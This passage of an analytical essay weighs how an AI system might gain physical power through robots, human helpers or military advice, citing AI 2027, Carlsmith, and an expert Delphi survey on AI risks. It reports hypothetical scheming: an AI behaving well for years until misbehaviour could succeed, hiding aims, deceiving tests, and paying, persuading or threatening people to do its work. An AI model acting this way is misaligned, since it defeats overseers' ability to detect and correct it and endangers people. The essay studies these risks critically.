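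Sceptics expect factory construction times and regulation to keep AI from transforming the economy quickly, according to Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a broader argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they argue that how fast its effects arrive will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's abilities. They also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks whose results are easy to verify and how well it does on open-ended ones. Running a factory involves both, since it is easy to count finished parts but harder to tell whether a cheaper supplier was a good choice.

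The market for humanoids supports their argument so far, since few of the robots have gone to factories despite Chinese subsidies.

Binder replies that slow adoption would only delay the industrial explosion. He writes that nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, so a few extra years are "a rounding error". He also expects AI workers to spread more quickly than cars or trains did, because employing them would be like hiring skilled people. This is a good reply to the claim that the explosion will never happen, but a few years matter to the question of whether people will hand over control too early, because engineers could use that time to find out whether the AI is safe.

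Carlsmith gives a better reason not to rely on delay. An AI system that planned far ahead might behave well for years after deployment, until misbehaving was likely to succeed. A clean record would therefore prove little, and the extra time would help only if people used it to learn how the system worked. Some machines also wouldn't require new factories, since a software update could give AI control of drones an army already owned.

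Still, Carlsmith thinks people might well correct the problem in time. He expects less capable systems to make clumsy attempts at gaining power, and serious incidents could lead to recalls, new laws or international bans. After nuclear accidents, for example, countries such as the United States built fewer reactors, perhaps too few. Climate change makes him less hopeful, because scientists had begun to agree on the danger by the 1980s and governments still have not solved the problem.

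### Would it need robots at all?

An AI system might get people to do its physical work. Carlsmith suggests that it could pay, persuade or threaten them, or make them promises, and that some people would knowingly help with a crime for money. In *AI 2027*, human workers willingly build the first robot factories for very high wages. If this is right, keeping AI away from robots would not be enough to keep it from gaining power.

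But people are less dependable helpers than robots. People can become suspicious, resign or go to the police, and a plan that needs thousands of them is hard to hide. An AI system that needed electricity and spare parts would also have to keep some people alive and cooperative until machines could replace them. The AI in *AI 2027* attacks only after it has a robot economy. AI could become dangerous without robots, but robots would remove one of its main reasons to keep cooperating with people.

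### Would a competitor deploy a machine it could not control?

Companies and armies have selfish reasons to avoid uncontrollable machines. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing about $20 billion directly, and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. Cruise lost its permit and then its business after one of its driverless taxis dragged a pedestrian. Commanders may also fear that such machines would harm their own troops.

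These incentives, however, offer little protection against a system that seems safe. In its January 2026 memorandum, the Pentagon accepts "imperfect alignment" for the sake of speed, but that phrase includes ordinary unreliability, so it does not show that the Pentagon would deploy a system it believed to be hostile.

### What 272 experts estimated

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to assess 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period to 2030.

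One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", in which AI developers or states race to deploy AI and so become more likely to release unsafe systems. On average, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from this at 16.6% if organisations took no new precautions, and about 7% if they took practical, affordable ones. Their estimate for dangerous AI capabilities fell proportionally less, from 21.5% to 12%. The experts may therefore think racing is easier to remedy than some other dangers, although Saeri and colleagues did not specify the precautions, so different experts may have imagined different ones.

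The 16.6% is not an estimate of the chance that AI will seize control of robots. The definition of competitive dynamics contains no reference to robots, and "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion or the collapse of democracy worldwide. A financial crash caused by rushed software could therefore count.

The figure may also be too high. The experts rated only risks in their own fields, and people who study a danger, or volunteer for a survey about it, may worry about it more than others do. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%, but those estimates are for a far worse event, such as one that kills 800 million people.

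### From narrow machines to general control

Companies and armies have already deployed some machines before they were reliable. Uber tested its cars with a single operator who was not watching the road, and Russia has probably used a drone that chooses its own targets. But these machines differ from those in the scenarios in more than their number:

| | Deployed so far | In *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
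| What the AI controls | One task, such as driving a taxi or finishing a drone's attack | Research, weapons and whole factories |
| Why it does harm | It makes mistakes | It pursues aims that it hides |
| How people could discover the problem | Crashes, wreckage and complaints | Tests that the AI can deceive |
| What people can do about it | Ground the machines or correct the software | Almost nothing, once robots run the economy |

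A driverless car that fails to recognise a pedestrian is evidence that people sometimes deploy AI too early, but not that the car's software wants power or that the same company would let one system run all its factories. The scenarios also assume that AI becomes far more capable, that it develops harmful aims, that testers fail to detect those aims, and that rivalry keeps officials from waiting for better tests. The history of cars and drones is relevant mainly to the last of these assumptions, and even in those cases rivalry was only one of several motives.

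General-purpose AI has come closest to physical power in military command, where people act on its advice. The Pentagon is developing AI agents to help plan campaigns and strikes. If officers are too rushed to question the agents' advice, the agents could influence whom an army attacks without controlling any robots.
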